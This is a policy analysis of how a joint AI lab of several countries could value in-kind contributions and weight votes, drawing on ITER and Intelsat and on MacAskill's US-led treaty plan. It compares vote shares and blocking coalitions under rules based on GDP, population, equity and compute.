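In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, guesses that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a leading AI lab. This would include $275–300 billion for chips and data centres, $80 billion to keep the support of voters and industries, and $65 billion for staff. Leicht expects the figures to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude, and wrote the essay partly as a plan and partly to show why governments will probably never try it. Europe would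 provide most of the money. Canada and Britain could contribute researchers, Japan and South Korea their positions in the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway good sites for data centres.

| Contribution | Obvious price | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Its face value | Exchange rates move, and early money carries more risk |
| Chips | What the state paid for them | They lose value quickly |
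| Data centres and power | Building costs and electricity bills | The host also gains jobs, taxes and physical control |
| Staff | Their salaries | Public salaries are far below what AI companies pay |
| Data | The cost of collecting it | Its value depends on what the model hasn't already learned |
| Chipmaking equipment | Its sale price | The price ignores the lack of other suppliers |
| Export licences | Nothing | Without them the lab may have no chips |

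Expertise is especially hard to measure. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the US and China. But a government can't contribute a citizen who works in California. If that researcher joins the lab and the lab pays the salary, the lab's accounts will show no contribution from the home country. In the same memo, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could supply money, compute, data or talent "in calibrated amounts", but they don't explain how to calibrate them.

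### How ITER puts a price on a magnet

ITER, the fusion project, had to solve a similar problem because its members build most of the reactor themselves and ship the parts to France. In-kind contributions make up more than 80% of the resources for construction. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) reprints the negotiators' agreements, which work like this:

1. The members agreed on their shares of the cost first. The EU pays 45.46% of construction (five elevenths), and the other six members pay 9.09% each.
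2. They took a cost estimate from a finished design and expressed it in a special unit of account. One thousand units, or 1 kIUA, equal $1 million at January 1989 prices. Construction came to 3,577.7 kIUA, so the EU owed about 1,626 and each of the others about 325.
3. They divided the components into about 90 packages and gave each a fixed value. The US took on the central solenoid, a large magnet, for 39.6 kIUA, or about 12% of what it owed.
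4. Members pay the rest in cash. To convert a payment into kIUA, ITER removes the inflation since January 1989 and translates the result into dollars.
5. Under the draft rules, a member earns credit as its part passes agreed milestones, so a promise alone earns nothing.

Because the members fixed the shares before they priced the parts, a member whose magnet was overvalued would spend less to meet its share but gain no votes. A lab that calculated votes from the total value of each member's contributions would give its members a much stronger reason to exaggerate that value.

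ITER also separates paying for a part from making it. Japan and the EU both wanted to host the reactor. As part of the deal that put it in France, the EU let Japanese suppliers make some of the components it had undertaken to provide, worth about 10% of construction costs. Japan therefore makes about 16% of the reactor by value and China about 8%, though both bear the same share of the cost. The EU pays five times as much as any other member, so at ITER hosting looks more like a benefit that a member pays for than a contribution that earns credit. An AI lab's members might see hosting its data centres the same way.

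### When a part costs more than its credit

If the central solenoid costs the US twice the expected amount, the US still gets credit for 39.6 kIUA. If it costs half as much, the US keeps the saving. The draft rules of 2006 add some exceptions and safeguards:

- If the council approves a design change that makes a part much more expensive, the member may ask for a remedy, but it has to prove the extra cost. If the change makes the part cheaper, the director-general may propose a lower credit.
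- A member that can't deliver a part must give ITER enough cash to buy it, whatever it costs by then.
- The EU, as host, pays for most large cost increases that come from changes in French regulations.
- The council can call on a reserve of 10% of the original estimate. Members share it in the usual proportions, and all of them must agree to use it.

ITER's construction later ran far over the 2006 estimate. Under these rules, a member that spends more than planned on its own components earns no extra credit, so the unit of account records each member's share of the planned reactor rather than its actual spending. This is reasonable, because it makes every member pay for its own inefficiency. But it depends on a finished design, which ITER had had since 2001, and nobody in 2027 could list the chips that an AI lab will need in 2031.

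### How ITER weights its votes

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires that members' votes "reflect their contributions" and leaves the numbers to the council's rules of procedure. Forethought could not find these rules and assumed that votes match cost shares, which would give the EU about 45%. The negotiators' draft of the rules gives the EU considerably less. The final version doesn't seem to be public, so the numbers may have changed.

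| Member | Share of construction costs | Votes during construction | Share of operating costs | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 45.5% | 3 of 9 (33%) | 34% | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Japan and the US, each | 9.1% | 1 of 9 (11%) | 13% | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia, each | 9.1% | 1 of 9 (11%) | 10% | 2 of 20 (10%) |

During construction, a decision needs six votes. The EU needs three partners to reach six, and the other six members could outvote it if they all agreed. During operation, a decision needs 11 votes from at least four members, so the EU, Japan and the US can't decide alone even though they have 12 votes together. The European Commission says the system respects contributions without letting one member dominate.

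These votes matter only when the members fail to reach consensus, and only for some decisions. Members must approve the total budget unanimously, but they can decide the annual budget within it by weighted vote.

ITER's votes are small whole numbers that stay fixed for a whole phase of the project, so an error in pricing a contributed magnet can't change anyone's voting power. A joint AI lab could copy this by sorting members into a few bands, for example one vote for paying 5–15% of the costs and two for 15–25%. Members near the edge of a band would still have reason to dispute how contributions are valued, but the others could stop arguing over small differences.

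### Chips, chip-hours and a common unit

Compute would be the lab's largest expense and probably its members' largest in-kind contribution. Different chips are usually compared in H100 equivalents, which measure a chip's performance relative to that of Nvidia's H100 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). For example, Epoch AI counts 150,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 380,000 H100 equivalents.

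Governments can measure computing power in a common unit. In early 2025 a US export rule, since dropped, limited how many advanced chips many countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

These units mostly measure how fast a chip can calculate. They reflect its memory and its connections to other chips much less, though both matter in a large training run. Ten thousand chips in one building are more useful to the lab than the same number spread across ten countries.

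The lab must also decide whether to count chips or the hours they are available. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that delivered chips can take time to install and bring online. Suppose two members each pledge 100,000 H100s for a year. One member's chips start in January and are available 80% of the time, which gives the lab 701 million chip-hours. The other's start in July and are available 60% of the time, which gives it 263 million. The pledges are equal if the lab counts chips, but the first member has supplied 2.7 times as many chip-hours.

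Chip-hours are the better measure because the lab can meter them itself and they have a market price. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from another American developer, xAI. The lab would still need to reject hours it couldn't use, such as time on chips that are too slow or too far apart.

### Which countries have the compute

The usual figures for late 2025 are about 75% of the world's AI compute for the US, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. Abecassis and colleagues use these figures, and the US and Chinese ones come from Epoch AI's count of where large clusters were located in May 2025. If the US and the EU ran a lab together and weighted votes by national compute, the US would have 94% of the votes.

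This count misses most of the world's chips. The clusters that Abecassis and colleagues list for the US, China and the rest of the G7 in October 2025 add up to 1.4 million H100 equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in the cluster data as lower bounds.

Newer estimates of the US share are fairly close. The October 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to put the US share of compute installed since 2022 at 72%. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* quotes 80% for the US and 5% for Europe. Estimates of China's share depend much more on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* use the same ownership data but different units.

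| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power of known large clusters, by location, May 2025 | 15% |
| Compute that has ended up in the country since 2022 | About 10% |
| Computing power of chips that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Electrical power of chips that Chinese companies own | About 11% |

The last two rows probably differ because the chips that Chinese companies can get use more electricity for the same work. The ownership count also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may be a third of China's total. If one member's share could be 5% or 15% depending on the definition, the treaty needs to specify which definition applies.

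National totals of computing power are also a poor measure of what governments can contribute. Five American companies own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, so even the US government would have to buy or rent most of what it contributed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers rent many clusters remotely, so a cluster's location doesn't establish who uses it.

### What an old chip is worth in year four

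Chips age quickly. By January 2026 the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. Stanford HAI estimates that world compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After three years at that pace, a fixed stock of chips has about 1/36 of its original share of the world total.

Suppose a lab has two member countries, P and Q, whose votes are proportional to their contributions. P gives $4 billion worth of chips in year one and nothing afterwards, while Q pays $1 billion in cash every year. The lab could count all past contributions at full value, as the Global Environment Facility does, or write them down as they age. The table assumes a write-down of 40% a year, which is an illustrative guess.

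| Year | P's vote share if contributions add up for ever | If all contributions lose 40% a year | If only chips lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 42% | 32% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% | 18% |

In the third column, P's $4 billion has shrunk to $0.86 billion by year four, and Q's four payments are worth $2.18 billion. The last column is unfair to P because the lab presumably spent Q's early cash on chips and electricity too, which have lost value just as fast.

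If contributions are never written down, P still has half of the votes three years after it stopped contributing. Writing them down quickly gives states a reason to let others contribute first, although the lab needs the chips most at the start. With an annual write-down of 20%, P would have 41% of the votes in year four, and with 60% it would have 14%. If decisions required two-thirds of the votes, P could block them at the 20% rate but not at the 60% rate.

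A lab could avoid choosing a depreciation rate for chips by crediting P each year for the chip-hours its chips deliver, at that year's rental price. P would keep earning votes as long as its chips were useful. Rental prices can rise in a shortage, so P might gain votes without doing anything, but its chips would also be worth more to the lab then. Cash would still need a depreciation rate, and Q's credit would have to fall about as fast as P's.

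### Who checks the prices

Under contribution-weighted voting, a council that decides what contributions are worth also sets its members' voting power. An AI lab should therefore use independent auditors, as EuroHPC does for in-kind contributions, and publish a list of reference prices before any member makes a pledge.

States could inflate their credit. A state could value donated chips at the price it paid two years earlier, or have its own power company charge the lab's site far more than other customers. Two states could also claim credit for the same data centre. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt site in France that France and the United Arab Emirates are both funding. If that site served a joint lab, France might claim credit for the land and power as well as its own money, and the Emirates might claim a share of the finished building.

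The simplest protection is to credit a contribution at no more than the lab would have paid for the same thing elsewhere, and to let the lab refuse contributions. This would keep members from getting too many votes for old chips or expensive electricity. It wouldn't work for data, because there is often nothing comparable to buy, so the lab might do better to accept data without giving votes for it.

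ITER's draft rules value seconded staff at the cost of ITER's own employees in comparable positions. The rule would suit an AI lab if the lab decided which position was comparable. Leicht expects senior researchers to cost $5–8 million a year each, so a government that could grade its own staff would be tempted to classify many of them as senior.

### Power that the formula misses

The price of a state's contribution can understate its importance if the state could withhold something essential. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Memory, a South Korean speciality, had risen to about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). If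 votes were weighted by payments and the Netherlands paid 5% of a lab's costs, it would get 5% of the votes, even though it could disrupt the supply of future leading AI chips.

Leicht would have the project's members use this power against the US by withholding EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory if Washington stopped selling chips to the project. Leicht considers this a very risky bet, partly because the same countries could use that leverage to secure access to American models instead.

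The US has the most leverage over the lab, whether or not it joins. Abecassis and colleagues admit that, in practice, access to enough compute means access to American chips. By refusing an export licence, the US could stop the lab more surely than any blocking minority could, and a voting formula would not include this leverage if the US weren't a member.

Members that can cut off essential supplies might not join without extra votes, which is a reason to grant them. But this would reward states for being able to do harm, and the votes would probably outlast the power once other suppliers appeared. The threat of a cutoff is also too drastic for routine disputes. Cutting off EUV machines would hurt the Netherlands' most important technology company, and factories would keep using the machines they already had. A Dutch government might consider it over the release of a dangerous model, but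 would be unlikely to do so over the choice of a director.

Binding commitments would probably work better than extra votes. Leicht suggests that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they can't take back if they leave. ITER's members accepted similar terms. None can withdraw in the first ten years, the EU can't withdraw at all, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction. An AI lab's treaty could also require members to grant the export licences it needs, and suspend the votes and model access of any that refused. That would discourage refusal, but it couldn't force a government to issue a licence.

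## The same lab under each voting rule: a worked comparison

The same voting rule can be fair in one group of countries and lopsided in another, so it helps to test each rule on specific members. One possible lab includes the US and eight allies, and another includes seven fairly large economies but not the US or China.

### MacAskill's plan for a US-led lab

The philosopher William MacAskill works out the US-led version in some detail, under the name "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, more cheaply than they can. The note includes a draft treaty in plain English, though MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

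There would be nine founders. The US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply things that chipmakers can't do without. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out would make China more likely to join later. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless it approved. They would own the project through equity, which pays a share of the profits and also carries votes. MacAskill divides the equity like this:

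- The US gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing" get 10%, even if they don't join. These are countries that don't train very large models without permission or attack members. Half of this reserve goes equally to each country and half follows population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals get no votes.

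MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling AI far more capable than people, but he gives the US 52% of the votes to make the project feasible. The US already dominates AI and, without a joint project, would probably dominate what came next as well. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the US could decide them alone and quickly. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include what values to train the AI to follow, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

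In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the same note, MacAskill admits that this leaves most of the world's population underrepresented, but he thinks the US might not accept less influence. In another footnote, he reports growing doubts about whether an international project is desirable at all.

### What the 52% is a share of

MacAskill's summary gives the US 52% of the votes, but 52% is its share of the equity, and not all equity is voted. Equity sold to companies carries no votes, and unsold equity has no owner to vote it. The US would have 52% of the votes only if countries bought the whole 23% and the reserved equity was voted too.

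| Equity that carries votes | Calculation | US vote share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52 / 100 | 52.0% |
| The founders' equity and the 23%, all sold to countries | 52 / 90 | 57.8% |
| The founders' equity and the reserve | 52 / 77 | 67.5% |
| The founders' equity only | 52 / 67 | 77.6% |

The reserve probably carries no votes, which would give the US 77.6% of the vote when the lab opens. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and lists only profits, access and assurances for countries that stay outside. Board seats also go only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and a country that received its equity free has invested nothing. However, the note ties votes to equity and gives them to countries, which suggests that the reserve does carry votes.

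The US has a simple majority in every row of the table, but whether it reaches two-thirds depends on the row. With 52%, it needs another 14.7 percentage points, which is almost everything the other eight founders own. With 67.5% or 77.6%, it needs no other member's support, though 67.5% is only just enough.

Selling equity would reduce the US share, but slowly. If the reserve doesn't vote, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the US dropped below two-thirds. If companies bought most of the equity instead, the US would keep at least two-thirds however much the lab raised.

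### The test that the draft treaty leaves out

The requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree is therefore the main check on the US in MacAskill's plan. Six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so the US would need the support of five of the other eight, and any four of those eight could block it. Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand could do so together, though they have only about 12% of the founders' population.

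The draft treaty omits this test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the draft as a more detailed version of the same proposal. But if governments adopted it as written, the US, with 77.6% of the votes, could release a model's weights, choose the company that develops the models, and amend the treaty, even if all eight other founders objected.

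The US could also protect its position. Under the draft treaty, refusing a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision. Only new members would bring the US below two-thirds of the vote, and it could refuse them by itself.

Founders would need the test even if the equity sold well. If countries bought all 23%, with China buying 10 percentage points of it, the US would have 57.8% of the votes and China 11.1%. Together they could pass a two-thirds vote without any other founder. MacAskill wants China to be able to join, and sets no limit on how much one country can buy.

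Two other parts of the plan treat the founders equally, however much they own. First, if it proves technically feasible, the lab would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that the weights could be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can split a key into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. This would enforce the founders' test even if the US ignored the treaty. It would work best on a model that nobody had started using, because running a model normally means decrypting it inside a data centre, and half of the lab's data centres would be in the US.

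The other is a set of kill switches for the data centres, which the leaders of every founding country could use. New Zealand would have the same switch as the US. MacAskill doubts that the US would accept this and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The draft treaty includes neither the lock nor the switches.

Another gap is that neither the note nor its draft treaty counts the budget as a major decision, so the US could apparently set it alone. CERN, ESA and ITER all make it harder for one member to decide what the others pay.

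### Borrowing Intelsat's limits

MacAskill modelled the plan on Intelsat, but Intelsat never relied on a two-thirds threshold alone to restrain the US. Its temporary rules required a 12.5-point margin over the largest member's share. That margin has the same effect however large the share is, whereas a fixed threshold no longer restrains a member whose share exceeds it.

If the eight allies divide their 15% equally, nothing has been sold and the reserve doesn't vote, each ally starts with 2.8% of the votes. The 40% cap in the permanent rules then moves 37.6 percentage points from the US to the allies, or 4.7 points each, which raises each ally's share to 7.5%.

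| Rule for a major decision | Allies the US needs | Allies who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the votes (draft treaty) | None | None |
| Two-thirds of the votes and of the founders (main text) | 5 of 8 | Any 4 |
| The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points (Intelsat, 1964) | 5 of 8 | Any 4 |
| Two-thirds of the votes, with a 40% cap (Intelsat, 1973) | 4 of 8 | Any 5 |

The 1964 margin has the same effect here as the founders' test, though this depends on the equal split. The cap constrains the US slightly less on major decisions but much more on ordinary ones. With 40% of the votes, the US would need two allies to pass a routine proposal, and seven of the eight other members could outvote it. This would largely defeat MacAskill's aim of having the US run the project day to day.

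Under Intelsat's other route, a proposal could pass if all but three Governors supported it, so six votes would be enough on a board of nine. Six allies could therefore overrule the US. In MacAskill's plan, a major decision needs the support of six founders, but that support alone is not enough.

MacAskill doesn't explain how the eight should split their 15%, and an equal split may not be realistic, because New Zealand would have to invest as much as Germany, whose economy is almost 20 times as large. If the split followed GDP, New Zealand would own about 0.2% of the equity. That is less than the 1% of investment needed for a board seat, so New Zealand's consent would still count as a founder's, but it would have no vote on the board. With that split and the 40% cap, and assuming all nine did sit on the board, the US would need between three and five allies, depending on which ones. Germany,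 Japan and the UK together would be enough.

### The nine founders under other rules

Comparing MacAskill's equity with other ways to divide the votes among these nine countries requires figures for population, GDP and compute. Populations for the US and India come from DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), those for Japan, Germany, France and the UK from the website Blue Marble Citizen, and the rest from the online *List of countries and dependencies by population*. GDP figures are the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecasts for 2026 at market exchange rates, the source for Kovalenko's *World’s largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*. Votes by GDP stand in for contribution-weighted voting, assuming each country pays in proportion to its economy, roughly as CERN's members do.

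Epoch AI estimates that the US has 72% of compute and China about 10%, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Even if the eight allies had all of that 18%, the US would have 72 / 90, or 80%, of the nine founders' total. The same method applied to the Federal Reserve's published cluster data for July 2025 gives a minimum of 83%. The true figure must be higher, because some of the remaining compute is in countries outside the group, such as the Gulf states.

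| Votes follow | US share | Smallest group that passes a simple majority | Smallest group that passes two-thirds | Can the US alone block at two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal votes) | 11% | Any 5 | Any 6 | No |
| Square root of population | 26% | 3, such as the US, Japan and Germany | 5 | No |
| Population | 45% | The US and one other | The US and two others | Yes |
| GDP | 59% | The US | The US and one other | Yes |
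| Equity at launch | 78% | The US | The US | Yes |
| Compute | At least 80% | The US | The US | Yes |

If votes were weighted by GDP, equity or compute, the US could pass ordinary decisions alone. Weighting by population comes closest to a compromise. The US could then pass an ordinary proposal with any one of Japan, Germany, the UK, South Korea or Canada, while the allies could pass one without the US only if all five of those countries and either Australia or the Netherlands agreed. Under a two-thirds threshold, the US could block any proposal but would need at least two partners to pass one. That is close to what MacAskill wants for major decisions, though the US would have to accept less than half of the votes while paying for more than half of the lab.

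Equal votes would let five allies commit American money against American wishes. If the five were the smallest economies, they would together have 15% of the group's GDP. Congress seems unlikely to agree, given how long it took to approve a much smaller change at the IMF.

MacAskill's equity split gives the US a vote share at launch about 18 percentage points larger than its share of the group's GDP. The founders are supposed to invest in proportion to their equity, so the US would also pay more than its economy's share. In return, it would get control. The eight allies would get an unusually cheap place in the lab, but they might not want one with so little influence.

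### Seven countries without the US or China

MacAskill thinks the allies would bargain better if they formed a coalition before talking to Washington. They could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the joint venture that France, Germany, Spain and the UK set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. Such a lab might include the UK, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. This membership is hypothetical but plausible, and it resembles the bridge powers that Abecassis and colleagues have in mind.

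| Member | Population (million) | GDP ($ trillion) | Equal votes | Votes by GDP | Votes by square root of population | Votes by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,470 | 4.51 | 14.3% | 17.0% | 43.2% | 77.1% |
| Japan | 122 | 4.46 | 14.3% | 16.9% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Germany | 84 | 5.33 | 14.3% | 20.2% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| France | 69 | 3.56 | 14.3% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| UK | 69 | 4.23 | 14.3% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
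| South Korea | 51 | 1.94 | 14.3% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| Canada | 41 | 2.42 | 14.3% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 2.2% |

India has 14% of the votes, 17%, 43% or 77%, depending on the rule. No other country's share varies nearly as much. These vote shares lead to the following coalitions:

| Votes follow | Smallest group that passes a simple majority | Smallest group that passes two-thirds | Smallest group that blocks at two-thirds |
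|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal votes) | Any 4 | Any 5 | Any 3 |
| GDP | 3, such as Germany, India and Japan | 4, such as Germany, India, Japan and the UK | 2, such as Germany and Japan |
| Square root of population | India and any one other | India and any three others | India |
| Population | India | India | India |

Square-root weighting is meant to limit the power of large countries, and it does so in the nine-founder lab, where it reduces the US share to 26%. It doesn't limit India enough here, because this council is too small and too lopsided for Penrose's argument to apply. India could still pass an ordinary proposal with Canada alone, while the other six members could pass one without India only if they were unanimous. India could also veto any proposal that needs a two-thirds majority.

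Applying Intelsat's 40% cap to the population votes would cut India's share from 77% to 40% and spread the excess among the other six members. India could no longer pass anything alone, but it could still block any two-thirds vote because the other six would have only 60%.

Votes by compute are harder to work out, because nobody seems to have published a reliable split of existing AI compute among these seven. Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France as marginal in its cluster data for May 2025, and small differences between them would be a poor basis for votes in a treaty. Counting announced projects instead would give South Korea and Canada, the two smallest economies of the seven, far more votes than they would get by GDP. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale plans that add up to 5 gigawatts in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.6 in Canada, while the largest planned clusters in Germany and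 the UK are above 500 megawatts. But these are mostly private companies' plans, and counting them would give governments a reason to announce more.

### When no member dominates the funding

Unlike in the other lab, no country in the seven-country lab gets more than about a fifth of the votes under GDP weighting, so none can pass or block anything alone at either threshold. The coalitions needed are also fairly similar under the two rules. A simple majority takes at least four countries with equal votes and three with votes by GDP, while two-thirds takes at least five and four. Most members would have little reason to fight over which rule to choose. Canada and South Korea would have the most reason, because voting by GDP would cut South Korea's share in half and Canada's by about a third.

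Requiring both majorities also blocks a smaller share of combinations among the seven than among the nine founders of the US-led lab. Among the seven, 29 combinations of members include at least two-thirds of the states, and 24 of them also supply two-thirds of the money. The other five each leave out two of the larger payers, such as Germany and India. Among the nine, 130 combinations include two-thirds of the states, but 37 fail the same test on GDP, all of which leave out the US. The financial test therefore protects several large payers in the first lab but gives the US alone a veto in the second.

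That makes a double majority of states and money a natural choice for the seven, although India might object. It has 77% of the group's people but would have 17% of the money-weighted votes and one of the seven state votes. India is also much poorer than the other members, with a GDP per head of about $3,000, compared with about $58,000 in Canada. If the lab discounted poorer members' payments, as CERN can, and votes followed payments, the discount would also reduce India's share of the votes.

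Adding a population test would give India a veto over every decision, whether the threshold is a simple majority or two-thirds. The EU's version of the rule limits such vetoes by requiring a minimum number of states to block a decision. In a lab of seven, requiring India to find two partners would probably reassure the others, and it would still leave India with more influence than its financial contribution alone would give it.

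Without a dominant member, small changes in GDP figures can matter more than they do in the US-led lab. On the October 2025 forecasts, India and Japan together have 33.9% of the votes by GDP, just enough to block a two-thirds decision. Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026* reports a later IMF estimate for India of $4.15 trillion, which puts it behind Japan and the UK. If only India's figure changed, the two countries would have 33.0% and could no longer block, for reasons unrelated to AI. The lab could reduce this effect by averaging GDP over several years, as CERN does with national income, or by sorting members into bands, as ITER does.

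The choice of rule would matter again if the US asked to join later. With equal votes, Germany's share would drop from 14.3% to 12.5%, as would every other member's. With votes by GDP, the US would get 54.6%, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone, and Germany would fall from 20.2% to 9.1%. Under a 40% cap, the US would need support from other members, though Germany's vote would be enough. The seven would find a cap easy to agree on at the start, when it affects none of them, and very hard to introduce once the US had joined.

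## How voting rules affect what states are willing to pay

A government decides both whether to join a joint AI lab and how much to pay. A voting rule can encourage membership but reduce funding, or the reverse. For example, giving every member a veto makes joining safer, but it also lets the most reluctant member hold down the budget.

### Deciding whether to join

Posner and Sykes describe two costs of any voting rule. Decision costs are the time and opportunities that members lose when a proposal needs many supporters. Exploitation costs are what a state loses when the others outvote it. A higher threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs, so each state should prefer the threshold with the lowest total.

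Posner and Sykes, as summarised by Forethought, predict that members with similar interests will accept lower voting thresholds, because a state loses little when countries that want roughly the same things outvote it. They predict the same of states that care more about the future, since those states can expect to win other votes later. They expect these patient states to be mostly rich, so they predict the lowest thresholds in organisations with only rich members.

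Existing treaties fit this pattern only in part. CERN's members are mostly rich and settle ordinary matters by simple majority, while the IMF, whose members vary widely, requires 85% of the voting power to change quotas. But ESA's members are about as rich and similar as CERN's, and they require unanimity for their five-year budget, which suggests that even close allies worry about being outvoted on money.

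There is some evidence for decision costs. Forethought cites a survey in which staff of international organisations rated bodies that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems, though staff may have their own reasons to dislike government vetoes.

A state also compares the lab with what it could get elsewhere. Leicht worries that the US would draw members away one at a time, perhaps by offering the UK huge data centre investments and an exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would reliably join at the start, and would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. A few extra votes in the council are unlikely to outweigh an American offer of that size.

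### The temptation to let others pay

Once a state has joined, it has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. Suppose seven members share a lab's output equally, and every dollar the lab spends is worth $3 to the group. Each member gets 43 cents of benefit per dollar, so none would volunteer an extra dollar, even though all would gain if everyone did.

A large country usually gets more of the benefit and so has more reason to pay. Druschke and Nievas trace this idea to Olson and Zeckhauser's 1966 study of NATO, and to Olson's phrase for the result, the "exploitation of the great by the small".

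A treaty can prevent free-riding by fixing each member's share of the bill, as CERN's does. Members then disagree about the size of the budget. For each extra dollar spent in the seven-member example, a member that owes 14% of the costs pays 14 cents for 43 cents of benefit and will vote for a bigger budget, while a member that owes 50% pays 50 cents for the same benefit and will vote against it. In practice a large economy would probably benefit more than a small one, which would narrow the difference between their positions.

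A lab can also deny its models to states that don't pay. This stops working once it publishes a model for anyone to download.

### A simple model of paying for votes

Contribution-weighted voting gives states another reason to pay. Suppose state i pays c, all members together pay C, and full control of the lab is worth w to i. If votes are proportional to payments, i's vote share is c/C. Assume for now that each percentage point of the votes is worth 1% of w to i.

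An extra payment by i raises both c and C, so the state's vote share grows more slowly than its payment. The gain in control from the next unit of money is

w × (C − c) / C²

The table applies this formula with payments in billions of dollars and w = $20 billion.

| State's payment | Total payments | Vote share | Vote share gained per extra $1 billion | Value of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 9 points (0.09w) | $1.8 billion |
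| 5 | 10 | 50% | 5 points (0.05w) | $1.0 billion |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 0.9 points (0.009w) | $0.18 billion |
| Any amount above a cap on votes | Any | At the cap | 0 | 0 |

These rates apply to a small extra payment. The state that pays $1 billion has good reason to pay more. The state that pays $5 billion would only break even, because it already has half of the votes and each new dollar mostly dilutes the voting weight of its own earlier payments. Under equal voting, the last column would be zero for every member.

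As the third row shows, if total payments grow tenfold, a state with the same 10% share gets a tenth as many votes for its next billion. If training costs rise as fast as Abecassis and colleagues project, votes would each year become a weaker reason to pay, unless control of the lab became more valuable at the same pace.

If n identical states care only about votes, each keeps paying until its next dollar buys one dollar's worth of control. Total spending comes to w(n − 1)/n, where w is the value each state places on full control. With w = $20 billion, two states would spend $10 billion in total and seven would spend $17.1 billion. Each state ends up with the same share of the votes as under equal voting. Economists use the same formula to study lobbying, where such spending is often wasted, but here the lab can spend the money on chips.

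If the seven states also get 43 cents of benefit from the lab's work for each dollar, votes only have to make up the remaining 57 cents, and total spending rises to $30 billion. Without weighted votes or a binding scale of payments, the same states would pay nothing.

### Where the model fails

Its weakest assumption is that every extra vote has some value. Votes matter only when they can change a result. In the lab with payments of 52%, 30% and 18%, suppose A pays $52 billion, B $30 billion and C $18 billion, and a simple majority decides. If B pays another $3 billion, A still has more than half of the votes, so B gains no power. All of B's gain comes when its payment passes $34 billion, because A then loses its majority and any two members can pass a proposal.

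C could do the same by raising its payment from $18 billion to just over $22 billion. B and C might therefore each wait for the other to pay, while A would have reason to add a few billion to stay ahead. Real governments would bargain over these thresholds instead of adjusting their payments smoothly along a curve.

Many states would also pay for things other than votes. Leicht suggests that middle powers outside the core group could contribute money in return for guaranteed access to the models, without full voting rights. ESA reassures large contributors by awarding contracts to their firms. Brookings reports that European states compete over who will host AI computing centres, whose company will lead, and who will get the jobs. A government with those priorities may prefer hosting a data centre to gaining another five percentage points of the vote.

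A voting rule that everyone accepts doesn't guarantee funding. Every national delegation voted for the EU's rules on AI gigafactories. In February 2025 the EU was aiming for €20 billion for the gigafactories, but the tender it opened in July 2026 offers at most €10 billion of public money, which Brookings describes as a step down.

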